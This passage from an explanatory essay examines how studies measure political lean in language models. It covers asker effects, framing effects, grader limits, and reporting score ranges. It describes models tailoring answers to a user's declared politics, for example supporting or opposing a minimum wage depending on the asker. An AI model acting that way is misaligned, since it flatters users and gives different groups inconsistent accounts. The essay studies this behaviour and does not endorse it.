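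This fits the claim, but a model could also name its own preferred answer as the one the asker wants. Two of the study's other results count against the stronger reading, that an imagined left-leaning academic causes the lean. First, on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models rated the unnamed asker at 3.9 on average, almost exactly the middle. Second, when the asker was a retiree or an "ordinary American", the answers moved away from the Democrats by only about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If an imagined academic caused the lean, an asker who was obviously someone else should have reduced it considerably.

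The effect of a stated party is therefore well established for these six models, all of which now have successors. It remains unclear whether the left lean under a plain prompt arises because the answers are tailored to a presumed academic asker. Törnberg and Schimmel don't claim that the lean would vanish with a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone could write one.

### Why a better grader doesn't remove the problem

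The prompt affects both questionnaire and free-text scores because it changes the model's answer before anyone scores it. Suppose a model supports a higher minimum wage when a progressive asks and opposes it when a conservative asks. Under forced choice, its answer would match the Workers' Party in the first case and the Enterprise Party in the second. In free text, a perfect evaluator would score the first answer as left-wing and the second as right-wing. Each method would score both answers correctly and still give the same model two different leanings.

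Free-text answers appear to change with both the prompt's wording and the apparent asker. In *Framing the Narrative*, loaded terms shifted the free-text answers of all ten models, according to each of the three LLM evaluators. The size of the effect was less certain, because the share of reversals for the downloadable models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the evaluator. The biographies were used only with multiple-choice questions, so the large shifts in the news-comment study discussed earlier are better evidence of the asker's effect on free text.

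If a model tailors its answer to the user, the answer stays tailored even when the user's words are hidden from the evaluator. Paired tests can miss this too, because a model could treat Anthropic's opposite requests equally and still tell declared conservatives and declared progressives different things. Testing both requests with each kind of asker would catch this, but it would require several times as many prompts.

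Researchers can report a range of scores across wordings and askers instead of a single score, and both 2026 studies of asker effects recommend something similar. An average is harder to report because each wording and asker must be given a weight. For example, on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), a hypothetical model might score −1.0 when users reveal nothing, −1.1 for declared progressives and +0.5 for declared conservatives. If 80% of its users reveal nothing and the rest are split evenly between the other two groups, the average is −0.86. If only 20% reveal nothing, it is −0.44.

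Outside researchers don't know which of these is closer to reality, because only the companies can see how often users mention a party before asking about the minimum wage. AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* argued in 2023 that a chatbot's political effects depend on what people ask and how they ask it, and that companies should publish reports on how people use their chatbots.
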